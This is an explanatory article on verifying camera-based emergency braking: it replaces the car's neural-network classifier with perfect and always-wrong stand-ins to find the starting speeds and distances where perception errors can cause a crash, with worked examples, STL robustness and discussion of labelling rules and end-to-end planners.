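# Bounding the safety of a physical system by replacing its neural-network classifier with a perfect one and a worst-case one

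## Emergency braking with a camera, and how its safety is stated and tested

An automatic emergency braking system stops a car without waiting for the driver when something blocks the road ahead. Many such systems detect obstacles with a camera and a neural network, a program trained on example images instead of built from rules an engineer wrote. The network is a classifier, which gives each image one label from a short list, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". A wrong label can delay braking and cause a crash. Engineers want to know exactly when this happens, but they cannot test the network on every image the camera might produce.

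From 2016 on, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a way around this. They replace the network in the simulation with simple stand-ins, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither stand-in needs an image, and comparing the two shows where the network's errors could matter.

### The car and its loop

A car with automatic braking is a cyber-physical system, meaning that software senses and controls a physical process. The camera takes a picture of the road, and the classifier turns the picture into a label. The classifier is the perception component, the part that converts sensor data into labels or estimates. The controller, an ordinary program, uses the label to decide whether to brake. That decision affects the car's speed and therefore its distance to the obstacle. As Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural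 Networks*, the vehicle's interaction with its surroundings produces new images, which go back into the network. Engineers call such a cycle a closed loop.

Because of the loop, a video of a drive is a poor test. If the car had braked a second earlier, every later image would have shown the obstacle from farther away, and the video does not contain those images. Engineers therefore use a simulator, which computes the car's behavior step by step. Its environment model represents the world outside the controller, including the positions of vehicles and obstacles.

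Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, built such a simulation in Simulink, a program for modelling physical systems. Their car has a four-speed automatic transmission and a controller that moves between safe, warning, braking and collision-mitigation modes. Radar measures the distance to anything within 30 m, and the camera with its classifier is responsible for whatever lies beyond. A much simpler car can keep that division of labour and still leave arithmetic that fits on the back of an envelope:

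| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed at the start, v | varies; 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the runs below |
| Distance to the obstacle at the start, d0 | varies; 60 m in the runs below |
| Deceleration once braking starts | 6 m/s² |
| Camera | 10 images per second, the first at time zero |
| Radar | always starts the brakes at 30 m |

The obstacle stands still in the car's lane. The car brakes at full force from the first "obstacle" label until it stops. This example ignores the time real brakes need to build up pressure. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 6) = v²/12 metres to stop, or 33.3 m at 20 m/s. The radar leaves only 30 m to stop, so safety at this speed depends on the camera.

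### Too many images, and no definition of a car

A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, and each number has one of 256 values. Dreossi and colleagues point out that this makes 256^(1000 × 600 × 3) possible images, and that number has about 4.3 million digits. The car takes fifteen images as it travels from 60 m to 30 m at a steady 20 m/s, so the whole approach has 256^27,000,000 possible image sequences.

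Most of these images are coloured noise that no road ever produces. To test only the realistic ones, somebody would have to specify which images are realistic and the right label for each. "How do you specify 'a car'?" Seshia (2021) asks in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. A rule in terms of pixels would have to cover cars of every make and colour, from every angle, at dusk, in rain, or half hidden behind a van. Such a rule would largely remove the need to train a network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues think that formally defining such a perceptual task is very hard, if not impossible, but that engineers can describe precisely what the whole system has to do.

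The usual substitute is an error rate measured on a test set. People label some thousands of images, and the error rate is the number of false alarms plus the number of misses, divided by the number of images. This is useful, but it doesn't determine whether the car crashes. Suppose the classifier misses the obstacle in the first image, at 60 m, and gets the next one right. The mistake delays braking by a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 2 m, and the car still stops with more than 24 m to spare. If the classifier misses the obstacle in all fifteen images, the car hits it. Either outcome is possible with the same error rate. The rate also counts a false alarm on an empty road as heavily as a miss, although a false alarm cannot make this car run into anything.

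Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose writing a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, for the car as a whole, and leaving the network without a formal definition of correctness. For the braking car, the specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. It refers to the positions of the car and the obstacle in the environment model, not to pixels or labels.

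The specification "never touch the obstacle" covers only collisions, so a car that brakes for every shadow satisfies it, as does a car that never moves. Limiting needless braking takes an additional requirement.

### "No collision" as a formula

To check a requirement automatically, engineers write it in a formal language. The Berkeley group uses signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. "No collision" becomes

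G[0,T](dist(t) > 0)

where dist(t) is the distance from the front of the car to the obstacle at time t. The G stands for "globally": the condition in brackets must hold at every moment from 0 to T. STL also has an operator F for "eventually", an operator U for "until", and the ordinary "and" and "not", so it can express requirements such as "the car comes to a stop within five seconds of braking".

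Papers define the safety requirement slightly differently. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) requires at least 2 m of clearance at all times. Seshia, Desai and colleagues require a minimum distance only while the car is moving, so a parked car doesn't violate the requirement when another vehicle pulls up close to it.

A run of the simulator either satisfies the formula or violates it, but STL also supplies a number, called robustness, that measures by how much. The calculation starts from the simplest part of the formula. For dist(t) > 0 the margin at time t is just dist(t). "Not" flips the sign of a margin, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and G takes the smallest margin over the whole time window. For the braking car, then, robustness is the smallest distance between car and obstacle during the run. If the brakes come on at distance b and the window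 is long enough for the car to stop, that distance is

robustness = b − v²/12.

If a run starts at 20 m/s from a distance of 60 m and the classifier labels the first image correctly, the brakes come on at 60 m. The robustness is then 60 − 33.3 = 26.7 m, so the run is safe.

If the classifier misses the obstacle in all fifteen images, the radar starts the brakes at 30 m, and the robustness is 30 − 33.3 = −3.3 m. The simulated car drives through the obstacle, and the negative value means it needed another 3.3 m to stop. A real car would have hit the obstacle about 3.8 seconds after the start, at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

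Dreossi and colleagues also report robustness values for their more elaborate car, which has a real network in the loop. Starting at 25 mph and 40 m, with a picture that the network got wrong, the car crashed, with a robustness of −24.60. Starting at 28 mph and 50 m, it stayed safe, with a robustness of 9.93.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) classes a robustness of zero as inconclusive, because the calculation gives dist(t) > 0 and dist(t) ≥ 0 the same number, although a car that just touches the obstacle violates only the strict version. The end of the window, T, must also be late enough that every run ends with the braking car at a standstill. With T = 3 seconds, the run with fifteen misses would pass, because the car is still 6.75 m short of the obstacle at that moment. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli,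 Zhou and Bak, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 inside the window and has a robustness of +0.42, but it goes over the limit shortly afterwards.

### Safe starts, counterexamples and proofs

A single run tests the specification from only one starting point, but an engineer wants the validity domain, the set of starting conditions and inputs for which the specification holds. For the full car, the inputs include the images, so the domain is as unmanageable as the image space. Fixing the classifier's behaviour in advance leaves only the speed v and distance d0, so the domain becomes a region on a two-dimensional chart. Dreossi and colleagues chart speeds from 0 to 40 mph against distances from 0 to 60 m. Their tool, Breach, approximates the region by simulating a sample of points.

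The car has a validity domain for each way the classifier might behave, rather than one overall. For example, the start at 20 m/s and 60 m is inside the domain if the classifier gets the first image right, but outside it if the classifier misses all fifteen images.

Falsification searches for a counterexample, a run that violates the specification, instead of mapping the whole domain. The search program proposes a start and an input, simulates the run, computes its robustness and uses that number to choose the next proposal. It stops when the robustness goes negative. A plain pass or fail would not guide the search, because a run that clears the obstacle by 26 m and one that clears it by 30 cm would both pass, while the robustness shows that the second is nearly a crash.

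The search is still difficult because those minima put kinks and separate valleys into the robustness function, so most tools use methods that don't need derivatives. A recent variant uses a large language model to propose inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this on a standard set of benchmarks. On 14 of 21 specifications, their program needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools to find a counterexample.

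Even a clever search that finds no counterexample does not prove the system safe. A program might simulate the 20 m/s start a thousand times, always with the obstacle in bright daylight, and never simulate the dusk scene in which the classifier fails. A proof would have to cover every run that the model allows. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise treats falsification as a sampling method and covers formal methods separately. Dreossi and colleagues search for counterexamples, and say that one cannot expect to prove a system correct when its model, like theirs, has highly non-linear physics and parts whose inner workings are hidden.

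Researchers still try to prove the safety of cars with cameras, but the images remain the hard part. One line of work replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images from the positions of things. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes verifying such pixel-level models in a closed loop as still difficult to scale. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes part of this difficulty to high-dimensional images, which make the computed set of states that the system might reach too loose, and tightening that set takes a lot of computation. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned model in place of perception, and has to bound all of that model's possible outputs before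 it can bound what the vehicle does next.

### Taking the network out

The Berkeley method uses no images at this stage, because the simulator already has the obstacle's position and can supply the correct label without a picture. The method replaces the network with a stand-in that always returns the correct label and computes the validity domain, then repeats the computation with a stand-in that always returns the wrong one. Both computations range over v and d0 alone. If a start is unsafe even with perfect labels, that points to a fault outside the classifier, such as in the brakes or the controller's rules. Starts that are safe with perfect labels but unsafe with wrong ones make up the region of uncertainty, where a closer look at the real network is useful. Seshia (2017), in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, calls it the region where the output of the machine-learning component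 "matters".

The research programme behind the method began with *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a short position paper by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry. They published the first version in July 2016, after a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University had called for white papers on safety and control for AI. The paper described five obstacles to proving properties of systems that learn, including the lack of a specification for perception and the difficulty of modelling a large network. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia developed a working procedure from two of its suggestions, specifying the whole system and replacing the learned part with something simpler, and presented it at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in May 2017. The journal version, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019), added a second braking car, with a network that detects cows on the road, in a driving simulator built on a game engine.

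## Taking the correct labels from the environment model

A simulation with the real network in it repeats the same steps ten times a second. Let s be the state of the car: its distance to the obstacle, its speed and whether the brakes are on. Let e be the scene, meaning everything else in the environment model, such as the obstacle's position and colour, the road and the light. The simulator draws an image x from the two, the network f turns the image into a label y, and the controller and the physics turn the label into the next state:

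x = render(s, e)

y = f(x)

next s = step(s, y)

The label is 1 for "obstacle" and 0 for "no obstacle". To remove the network, an engineer replaces the first two lines with one that uses the ground-truth label g(s, e). A short piece of ordinary code computes this correct label from the positions in the environment model. At every step, the perfect classifier returns g(s, e) and the always-wrong classifier returns 1 − g(s, e). Neither calls render, so the simulator draws no images.

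For the braking car, the simplest g returns 1 whenever something stands in the lane ahead. A start at 20 m/s and 60 m then goes like this:

| | Real network | Perfect classifier | Always-wrong classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | f(render(s, e)) | g(s, e) | 1 − g(s, e) |
| Label at 60 m | depends on the image | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes start at | 60 m, 30 m or somewhere between | 60 m | 30 m, by radar |
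| Robustness | between −3.3 and 26.7 m | 26.7 m | −3.3 m |

With the real network, a run depends on v, d0 and every pixel of up to fifteen images, but the pixels affect the car only through y. When y comes from g instead, the first state determines the first label, that label determines the second state, and so on until the car stops. The scene is the same in every run, so v and d0 determine the whole run. The obstacle's paint and the angle of the sun have no effect because g doesn't use them. Covering the chart of Dreossi and colleagues in steps of 1 mph and 1 m would take 41 × 61 = 2,501 runs for each stand-in.

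The simulator has to compute g separately in each run. One second after the start, the car with the perfect classifier is 43 m from the obstacle and has slowed to 14 m/s, while the car with the always-wrong classifier is 40 m away and still moving at 20 m/s. If the obstacle were moving or partly hidden by a hedge, the correct label at that moment could differ between the two runs, so correct labels saved from one can't be reused in the other.

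### Where to cut

The example car brakes at the first "obstacle" label. Real cars usually process the labels before braking. A filter may require several detections in a row, so that one false alarm doesn't stop the car, and a tracker may link detections from successive images into one moving object. The stand-in can go before or after this processing.

Suppose the controller has a filter that waits for three "obstacle" labels in a row. If the car starts 36 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, even a flawless network produces the third label only at 32 m, and the car crashes with a robustness of −1.3 m. If the engineer replaces the filter along with the network, and the stand-in reports a confirmed obstacle immediately, the car brakes at 36 m and stops with 2.7 m to spare. The second simulation is wrong because it omits a delay that the real car always has.

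This is a reason to make the cut directly after the network and keep all the ordinary code. Doing so also ensures that any difference between the two stand-ins comes from the labels alone.

The later cut makes sense when the camera has no label of its own to replace. Dreossi and colleagues point out that real vehicles often fuse the raw outputs of cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar, and use further learned components to extract the position and type of each object. The fused object list may then be the first signal with a clear meaning. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) cuts late. It treats sensing and perception together as one black box that estimates the state, and describes each run as a pair of histories, the true states and the estimated ones. Only a known, deterministic control loop comes after the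 cut. An engineer who cuts late has to build the filter's delay into the stand-in by hand.

At either cut, the stand-in should match the real network's timing. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, the stand-in should compute the correct output for the moment the camera took the image and deliver it 0.2 seconds later. At 20 m/s, this delay moves the start of braking from 60 m to 56 m. The stand-in should also produce an output only once per image, ten times a second. If it produced one at every simulator step, of which there may be a thousand a second, it would report an obstacle that comes into view between two images up to a tenth of a second too early.

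The other sensors stay as they are. For their chart with perfect labels, Dreossi and colleagues also assumed that the radar measures every distance exactly. The comparison is still fair as long as the run with wrong labels uses the same assumption. Otherwise, part of the difference between the two charts comes from the radar.

### What counts as true

The environment model contains the exact position of every object, including those hidden from the car's cameras. Whoever defines g therefore has to decide whether it returns 1 for an obstacle behind a parked truck.

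Suppose the truck hides the obstacle until the car is 32 m away. If g goes by position alone, the perfect classifier brakes at 60 m and the car stops with 26.7 m to spare. If g counts only what is in view, the car brakes at 32 m and crashes. Under the position rule, the starting state is safe with perfect labels and unsafe with wrong ones, so it falls in the region of uncertainty, and engineers would try to improve a network that could not have detected the obstacle in time. Under the visibility rule, the starting state is unsafe even with perfect labels, which correctly shows that the car needs to drive more slowly past parked trucks or use another sensor. The position rule is still worth a separate run to estimate how much a better sensor could help.

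Researchers who train driving software in simulators have found the same gap. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pictura* that fast simulators usually give the driving program the positions and exact speeds of nearby vehicles, even those out of sight. A program trained this way can learn to react to things a camera could never show it. When they trained a program on camera views instead, it learned to slow down where its view ended and speed up again once the road ahead was clear.

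In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap affects a network that learns to imitate a rule-based driver. The rule-based driver reads the true state of the world from the simulator, while the network uses sensor data. They stopped the rule-based driver from reacting to road users outside the network's camera view, taking into account their size, the weather and the time of day, and made it drive more cautiously in poor visibility. A network trained on the new drives scored 34.1 on a set of long routes, up from 22.5, and 84.9 on a set of short ones, up from 83.6. The rule-based driver's own performance didn't change. Nguyen and colleagues made the changes together, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from visibility alone, and the result is about training, not safety checks.

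Applying a visibility rule still doesn't require realistic images, because geometry alone determines whether anything blocks the line from the camera to the obstacle. The simulator of Yin and colleagues draws road users as untextured boxes and produces two million such views a second on a single graphics processor. However, the environment model must contain the things that block the view. Yin and colleagues had to add walls and parked cars to the simulator they started from.

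The correct label also needs a distance limit, because at some distance it becomes unreasonable to call "no obstacle" a mistake. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 1.5 m high fills 25 rows of the image at 60 m but only 7 or 8 at 200 m. If the limit is 50 m, the perfect classifier triggers the brakes at 50 m and the car has 16.7 m to spare. The always-wrong classifier returns "obstacle" at 60 m, where the correct label is 0, so it brakes earlier than the perfect one.

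For a partly visible obstacle, g needs a threshold, such as half of the obstacle in view. The best source for this threshold is the instructions people followed when labelling the training images. If nobody wrote any, the engineer can run a strict and a lenient version of g and see which starts get a different result. The rule can represent fog or darkness as a shorter viewing distance, but the viewing distance then becomes a third input alongside v and d0, and each added input makes the chart larger.

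### More than two labels, and numbers instead of labels

Dreossi and colleagues define their stand-ins for two labels and state that this loses no generality, but extending the definitions to more labels takes some work in practice. A network with K labels can be wrong about each image in K − 1 ways, and their effects can differ a lot. Suppose the labels are "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "nothing", and a stationary van is ahead. The wrong label "pedestrian" starts the brakes at 60 m, as the right one would, while "nothing" leaves the car relying on the radar. "Always wrong" therefore describes a family of stand-ins, and if the wrong label can change from image to image, the fifteen images allow 2^15 = 32,768 sequences in which every label is wrong.

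If the controller treats vehicles and pedestrians alike, the engineer can merge the two labels into "obstacle" and use 0 and 1 again. If it brakes harder for pedestrians, merging would hide that difference, so each wrong label needs its own run. With the arbitrary classifier, which may return any label at any step, the engineer doesn't have to choose which wrong label to test.

The worst case is harder to define for numerical outputs. If the true distance is 60 m, estimates of 59.99 m and 10 km are both wrong, so "always wrong" is a useful description only with a limit on the error. Suppose the controller brakes at the first estimate of 40 m or less. At 20 m/s, correct estimates start the brakes at 40 m, and the car stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle. If every estimate is 5 m too long, the brakes start at 34 m and the car stops 0.7 m short. If every estimate is 8 m too long, they start at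 32 m and the car crashes.

Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with a speedometer. A driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit. Sayan Mitra's team at the University of Illinois, Urbana-Champaign, turned this into what they call a perception contract, a stated range of error within which they can prove the vehicle safe. The proof depends on the stated range being correct, and that range has to come from outside the simulation.

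A network that draws boxes around objects needs an error limit for the edges of each box. It also needs a rule for missing boxes, because a limit on the edges doesn't cover them.

### Checking the cut by replaying real labels

Before trusting either replacement classifier, an engineer should check that the network has been separated from the rest of the simulation at the right place. The engineer first runs the simulation with the real network classifying images, while the simulator records every label with its delivery time, and the car's position and speed at every step. The engineer then replaces the network with a small program that returns the recorded labels at the recorded times, and reruns the simulation from the same v and d0. If the separation is right, the second run should match the first at every step.

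Recordings are normally a bad way to test a car because they don't react to what it does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares such a test to stepping into a video replay. The check avoids this problem because the runs should be identical. The same labels lead to the same braking and therefore the same positions, so the recorded labels remain correct. If the runs differ, the engineer has found a fault, and the recording is no longer valid from that point on.

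The size of the difference helps to locate the fault. If the replayed car brakes at 58 m and the original braked at 60 m, the labels are arriving one image late. A less regular difference suggests that the controller gets something from the network besides the label. Many networks also output a confidence, a number for how strongly they favour the label they return, and *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* recommends that designers use it. If the controller uses the confidence, the stand-in has to supply it along with the label, so someone has to choose confidence values for both the perfect classifier and the always-wrong one.

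Some simulators also contain random elements. Running the original twice with the same random seed shows whether the simulator's runs are reproducible.

The choice of recorded runs matters because the example car keeps braking after the first "obstacle" label. A run in which the network gets the first image right therefore tests only one label, while a run with several misses before a detection tests many more. However many runs match, the check covers only the wiring. It never calls g, so it can't detect a bad truth rule.

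### When the truth doesn't fit the network or the road

The second braking car of Dreossi and colleagues uses a network that sorts images into "cow" and "not cow". If g returns 1 for anything in the lane and a fallen tree lies 60 m ahead, the perfect classifier starts the brakes at once. A flawless cow detector labels the tree "not cow", which is correct by the standard of its training images, so the car keeps going until the radar takes over, and it crashes. The chart for the perfect classifier therefore marks this starting state as safe, although no amount of training on cows could make the car safe there.

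The training labels can also cover more than g does. If the labellers marked every cow, including those in the field beside the road, a network that has learned its task perfectly will brake for those cows too. If g covers only the lane, this braking counts as error.

Both problems come from writing g without checking how the training labels were produced. Most such problems show up when people label images of a few hundred rendered scenes under the original instructions and their labels are compared with g. Where the two disagree, either g has to change or the network needs a different training set. This test uses images, but only once and without running the closed loop.

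A gap in the environment model is harder to find because it produces no disagreement. If the model contains no ladders, no run includes one, g never returns 1 for a ladder, and both charts look complete. The model's physics can also have gaps. On a slippery road that allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the car needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. With perfect labels, the start at 60 m was safe by a wide margin, but on this road it ends in a crash.

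In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list everything that matters about rush-hour traffic, let alone model how it all behaves. They also warn that if the model allows for anything imaginable, the analysis reports too many impossible crashes to be useful. They suggest writing down assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the specification and that the car can monitor while it drives. For the braking car, these might include a dry road and a stationary obstacle, and a car that measures its tyres' grip could detect when the road isn't dry. By 2017 they had extracted such assumptions automatically only in simple cases.

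Waymo argues that driving without a human in the car reveals situations that simulations might miss. The company has an interest in saying so, since it has driven more than 200 million such miles and most rivals have driven very few. But the argument is hard to dispute, because an environment model contains only what somebody thought to include.

### Driving networks that have no label to replace

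Everything so far assumes that the controller receives a label computed from the camera image. Many newer systems are "end-to-end", but that doesn't necessarily mean a single network that turns pixels into steering. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that the term describes a way of training and that a system trained end-to-end can still have modules. Whether the substitution works depends on what input the path planner receives.

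Waymo's driving system has part of what the method needs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a module that merges camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are long strings of learned numbers with no fixed meaning. Engineers can compare the object list with what is really in the scene, and in a simulator they could replace it with the correct list. But the embeddings would have to come from sensor data, so the simulator would still have to generate that data. And if the corrected list has no van but the embeddings reflect one, the planner receives contradictory inputs that a real perception error might never produce.

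It may be better to apply the analysis to Waymo's separate validation layer, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo says its structured outputs, such as the object list, make this kind of check possible. If a layer like this worked from the object list alone, an engineer could feed it perfect objects and then wrong ones, while allowing the planner to propose any path. The analysis would then only need to cover the layer, not the planner.

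Tesla went further towards a single network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says the company once favoured separate modules because engineers could find faults in them more easily. Understanding AI reports that Tesla scrapped the old code a couple of years ago. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, a claim that also helps Waymo promote its own product.

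A research system can produce perception outputs that its planner doesn't depend on. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) looks at TransFuser, a planner whose developers also train it to detect other road users and map the scene from above. It scored 83.6 on a driving benchmark with this extra training and 82.6 without it, so it hardly needs those outputs to drive. If the outputs only branch off from the features that the planner uses, overwriting them with the correct labels doesn't change the car's path. An engineer can test for this in an afternoon by overwriting the outputs and checking whether the path changes.

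Other planners drop such outputs entirely. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the planner from *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) and compresses the images from each of four cameras into 16 tokens, which are again lists of learned numbers. Li and colleagues have already put their version into the planning software of a real vehicle. The planner receives only the resulting 64 tokens from the cameras, so finding a place to cut is easy. But g is missing, because even if the environment model puts the obstacle at exactly 60 m, nobody can say which 64 tokens would be correct.

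The planner of Kirby and colleagues does have one interpretable output. It generates several candidate paths and scores each one on safety and other criteria, which it learned to do by imitating an oracle. A simulator could replace the planner's safety scores with the oracle's own, which would test how well the system judges its candidates. The candidates would still depend on the images, so the simulator would still have to render those images.

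Researchers can also try to change the network's internal representation of the traffic directly. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains small linear models, called probes, to read a network's predictions of where other vehicles will go from its internal numbers, and then shifts those numbers towards a different prediction. Across three driving models, the car's own plan, also read with a probe, changed in 113 of 181 cases. This is good evidence that the predictions affect the plan, but the method is much less reliable than replacing a label, which the controller has to act on every time. In the other 68 cases, the plan may not have depended on the vehicle whose predicted path was changed, or the information may have reached the plan by another route.

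The remaining option is to keep the whole network and replace the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* does this with a learned model that produces observations from the vehicle's state and some random numbers, which represent everything about the image that the state doesn't determine. To look for crashes, a program samples many combinations of starting state and random numbers and simulates each one. This method requires no truth rule, but the input is no longer just v and d0, because it also includes the random numbers.

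## Computing where the system is safe with each stand-in classifier

The first half of the algorithm that Dreossi and colleagues published in 2017 sorts starting conditions by running the two stand-ins one after the other:

1. Put the perfect classifier in place of the network. The result is the optimistic model, M+.
2. Compute the validity domain of M+. Call it U+.
3. Put the always-wrong classifier in place of the network. The result is the pessimistic model, M−.
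4. Compute its validity domain, U−.
5. Remove U− from U+. The starts that remain, written U+ \ U−, are the region of uncertainty.

The second half of the algorithm restores the real network and searches for its mistakes inside that region. The first half needs only a simulator and a way to compute a validity domain, and for the braking car it can be done by hand.

### The braking car by hand

With perfect labels, the brakes come on at the starting distance d0 and the car needs v²/12 metres to stop. It is safe if

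v²/12 < d0.

With always-wrong labels, the radar starts the brakes at 30 m, or immediately if the car starts closer than that. The car is safe if

v²/12 < min(d0, 30).

A start belongs to the region of uncertainty if it meets the first condition and fails the second, which comes down to

30 ≤ v²/12 < d0.

So the camera matters when the car is going at least 19.0 m/s (68 km/h), and so needs at least 30 m to stop, and has more than its stopping distance available. The region includes no starts within 30 m, because there the radar brakes immediately whatever the camera reports.

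Here are three speeds at a starting distance of 45 m:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Robustness, perfect labels | Robustness, always-wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 27 m | 18 m | 3 m | safe with both |
| 20 m/s | 33.3 m | 11.7 m | −3.3 m (impact at 6.3 m/s) | region of uncertainty |
| 24 m/s | 48 m | −3 m (impact at 6.0 m/s) | −18 m (impact at 14.7 m/s) | unsafe with both |

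At 18 m/s, the engineer doesn't need to improve the camera. The car stops even if the camera misses the obstacle in every image, provided that always-wrong labels are the worst case, which isn't true of every car. The result depends entirely on the radar and the brakes, so they deserve the engineer's attention. If the brakes slow the car at only 5.4 m/s² instead of 6, the 3 m margin is gone.

At 20 m/s, whether the car crashes depends on the network's labels, so this is the speed at which testing the network on images is worthwhile. The engineer could also buy a radar with a range of 34 m, which would make the camera unnecessary at this speed.

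At 24 m/s, training the classifier further cannot prevent the crash. The car has to approach more slowly (below 23.2 m/s), brake harder (above 6.4 m/s²) or detect the obstacle from more than 48 m away. Correct labels still cut the impact speed from 14.7 to 6.0 m/s, which could make the crash much less harmful to the people inside. Both crashes violate the specification "never touch the obstacle", so an engineer who cares about impact speed needs a second specification for it.

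### Skipping the pessimistic model

Dreossi and colleagues note that the algorithm also works without M−. The engineer computes only U+ and treats all of it as the region of uncertainty. This is cautious because U+ contains every start that is safe with correct labels, including all those that wrong labels could make unsafe. The engineer also doesn't have to define "always wrong", which is awkward for a network with many labels or a numerical output.

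Skipping M− means that the later search for the network's mistakes has to cover an area almost nine times as large. On a chart of speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 60 m, U+ takes up about 60% of the area and the true region of uncertainty about 7%. From most of the extra starting points, the radar would have stopped the car anyway. Mistakes there are harmless, but confirming that takes a full simulation.

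The shortcut also saves very few runs for this car. With the perfect classifier, a chart in steps of 1 m/s and 1 m takes 31 × 61 = 1,891 runs. The second chart, for the always-wrong classifier, is identical up to 30 m. Beyond 30 m, the always-wrong classifier lets the car continue at a steady speed until the radar takes over, so at a given speed every start from 31 to 60 m ends in the same braking. One run per speed covers all of those starts, so the second chart needs only 31 extra runs.

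### The Simulink study

The safe region is harder to work out by hand for the car in the first case study of Dreossi and colleagues. The car's controller chooses its mode partly by the time to collision. In warning mode, the driver is supposed to brake, and the car takes over only if the driver doesn't. The chart covers speeds from 0 to 40 mph and distances from 0 to 60 m, with a stationary vehicle ahead. The specification is again "no collision".

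Dreossi and colleagues first computed the domain with perfect labels. They then considered starting distances of 30 m or more with a classifier that mislabels every picture, because the controller uses the classifier only beyond 30 m.

Fast, close starts are unsafe in both charts. From 4.88 m, for example, the car crashes at any speed from 4 to 40 mph, whatever the classifier outputs. The region of uncertainty lies above the 30 m line. The starts chosen from it for closer study run roughly along a diagonal, from 24 mph at 35 m to 31 mph at 56 m. The real network caused a collision from some of them but not others.

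The hand-worked car would have no region of uncertainty on this chart, because at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) it stops in 26.6 m, which is within its radar's range. From 4.88 m it would be safe up to 17 mph, whereas the Simulink car fails from that distance at 4 mph. Both cars divide sensing between camera and radar in the same way, so the difference must come from everything else, such as how late and how hard the controller brakes. The region of uncertainty therefore depends on the whole car, and an engineer can shrink it by improving the brakes without changing the network.

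### What a grid can miss

The obvious way to compute a validity domain is to lay a grid over the chart, simulate the system at every grid point and colour the point safe or unsafe. The French laboratory Verimag, which hosts Breach's home page, lists such parameter sweeps among the tool's uses, along with random testing and guided falsification. Dreossi and colleagues drew their charts from Breach's verdict on each run, satisfied or violated, and used the robustness number only to search for counterexamples.

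A grid can miss parts of the region of uncertainty that fall between its points. At 45 m, the example car's region of uncertainty runs from 19.0 to 23.2 m/s. A grid with steps of 8 m/s has points at 16 and 24 m/s. The first is safe with both classifiers and the second with neither, so the grid shows no region of uncertainty at 45 m, and the engineer would conclude that the camera makes no difference. Steps of 2 m/s find the region at 45 m but still miss its tip between 30 and 33.3 m, where it is narrow enough to fit between the points at 18 and 20 m/s.

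A finer grid would locate the boundary more precisely, but bisection needs far fewer simulations if lower speeds are always safer. At a fixed distance, the engineer simulates the middle of the speed range, keeps the half that contains the switch from safe to unsafe, and repeats. For speeds between 0 and 30 m/s, nine simulations locate the boundary to within 0.06 m/s, while a grid would need about 500 for the same precision.

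But halving finds one boundary, and there may be several. Suppose the correct label has a distance limit of 50 m. The car approaches at 24.2 m/s and needs 48.8 m to stop. Between two images it travels 2.42 m. Then:

- From 50 m, the first image already shows the obstacle in range. The car brakes at 50 m and stops with 1.2 m to spare.
- From 50.5 m, the first image comes too early. The second comes at 48.1 m, and the car crashes.
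- From 52 m, the second image comes at 49.6 m, and the car stops in time again.

The pattern repeats every 2.42 m, so the chart has stripes of safe and unsafe starts. The stripes are real because the outcome depends on where along the road the camera takes its pictures. A grid with points at 50, 55 and 60 m would show one safe start followed by two unsafe ones, making the car appear safer when it starts closer to the obstacle.

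These stripes also rule out a common way to run fewer simulations, which is to fit a smooth surface to the robustness values and draw the boundary where the surface crosses zero. Just beyond 50 m, the robustness jumps from +1.2 to −1.2 m without passing through zero. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, explain that a smooth fit tends to blur such a jump and put the boundary in the wrong place. They fit the boundary directly to the safe and unsafe results, and spread each new batch of runs along the current estimate of the boundary.

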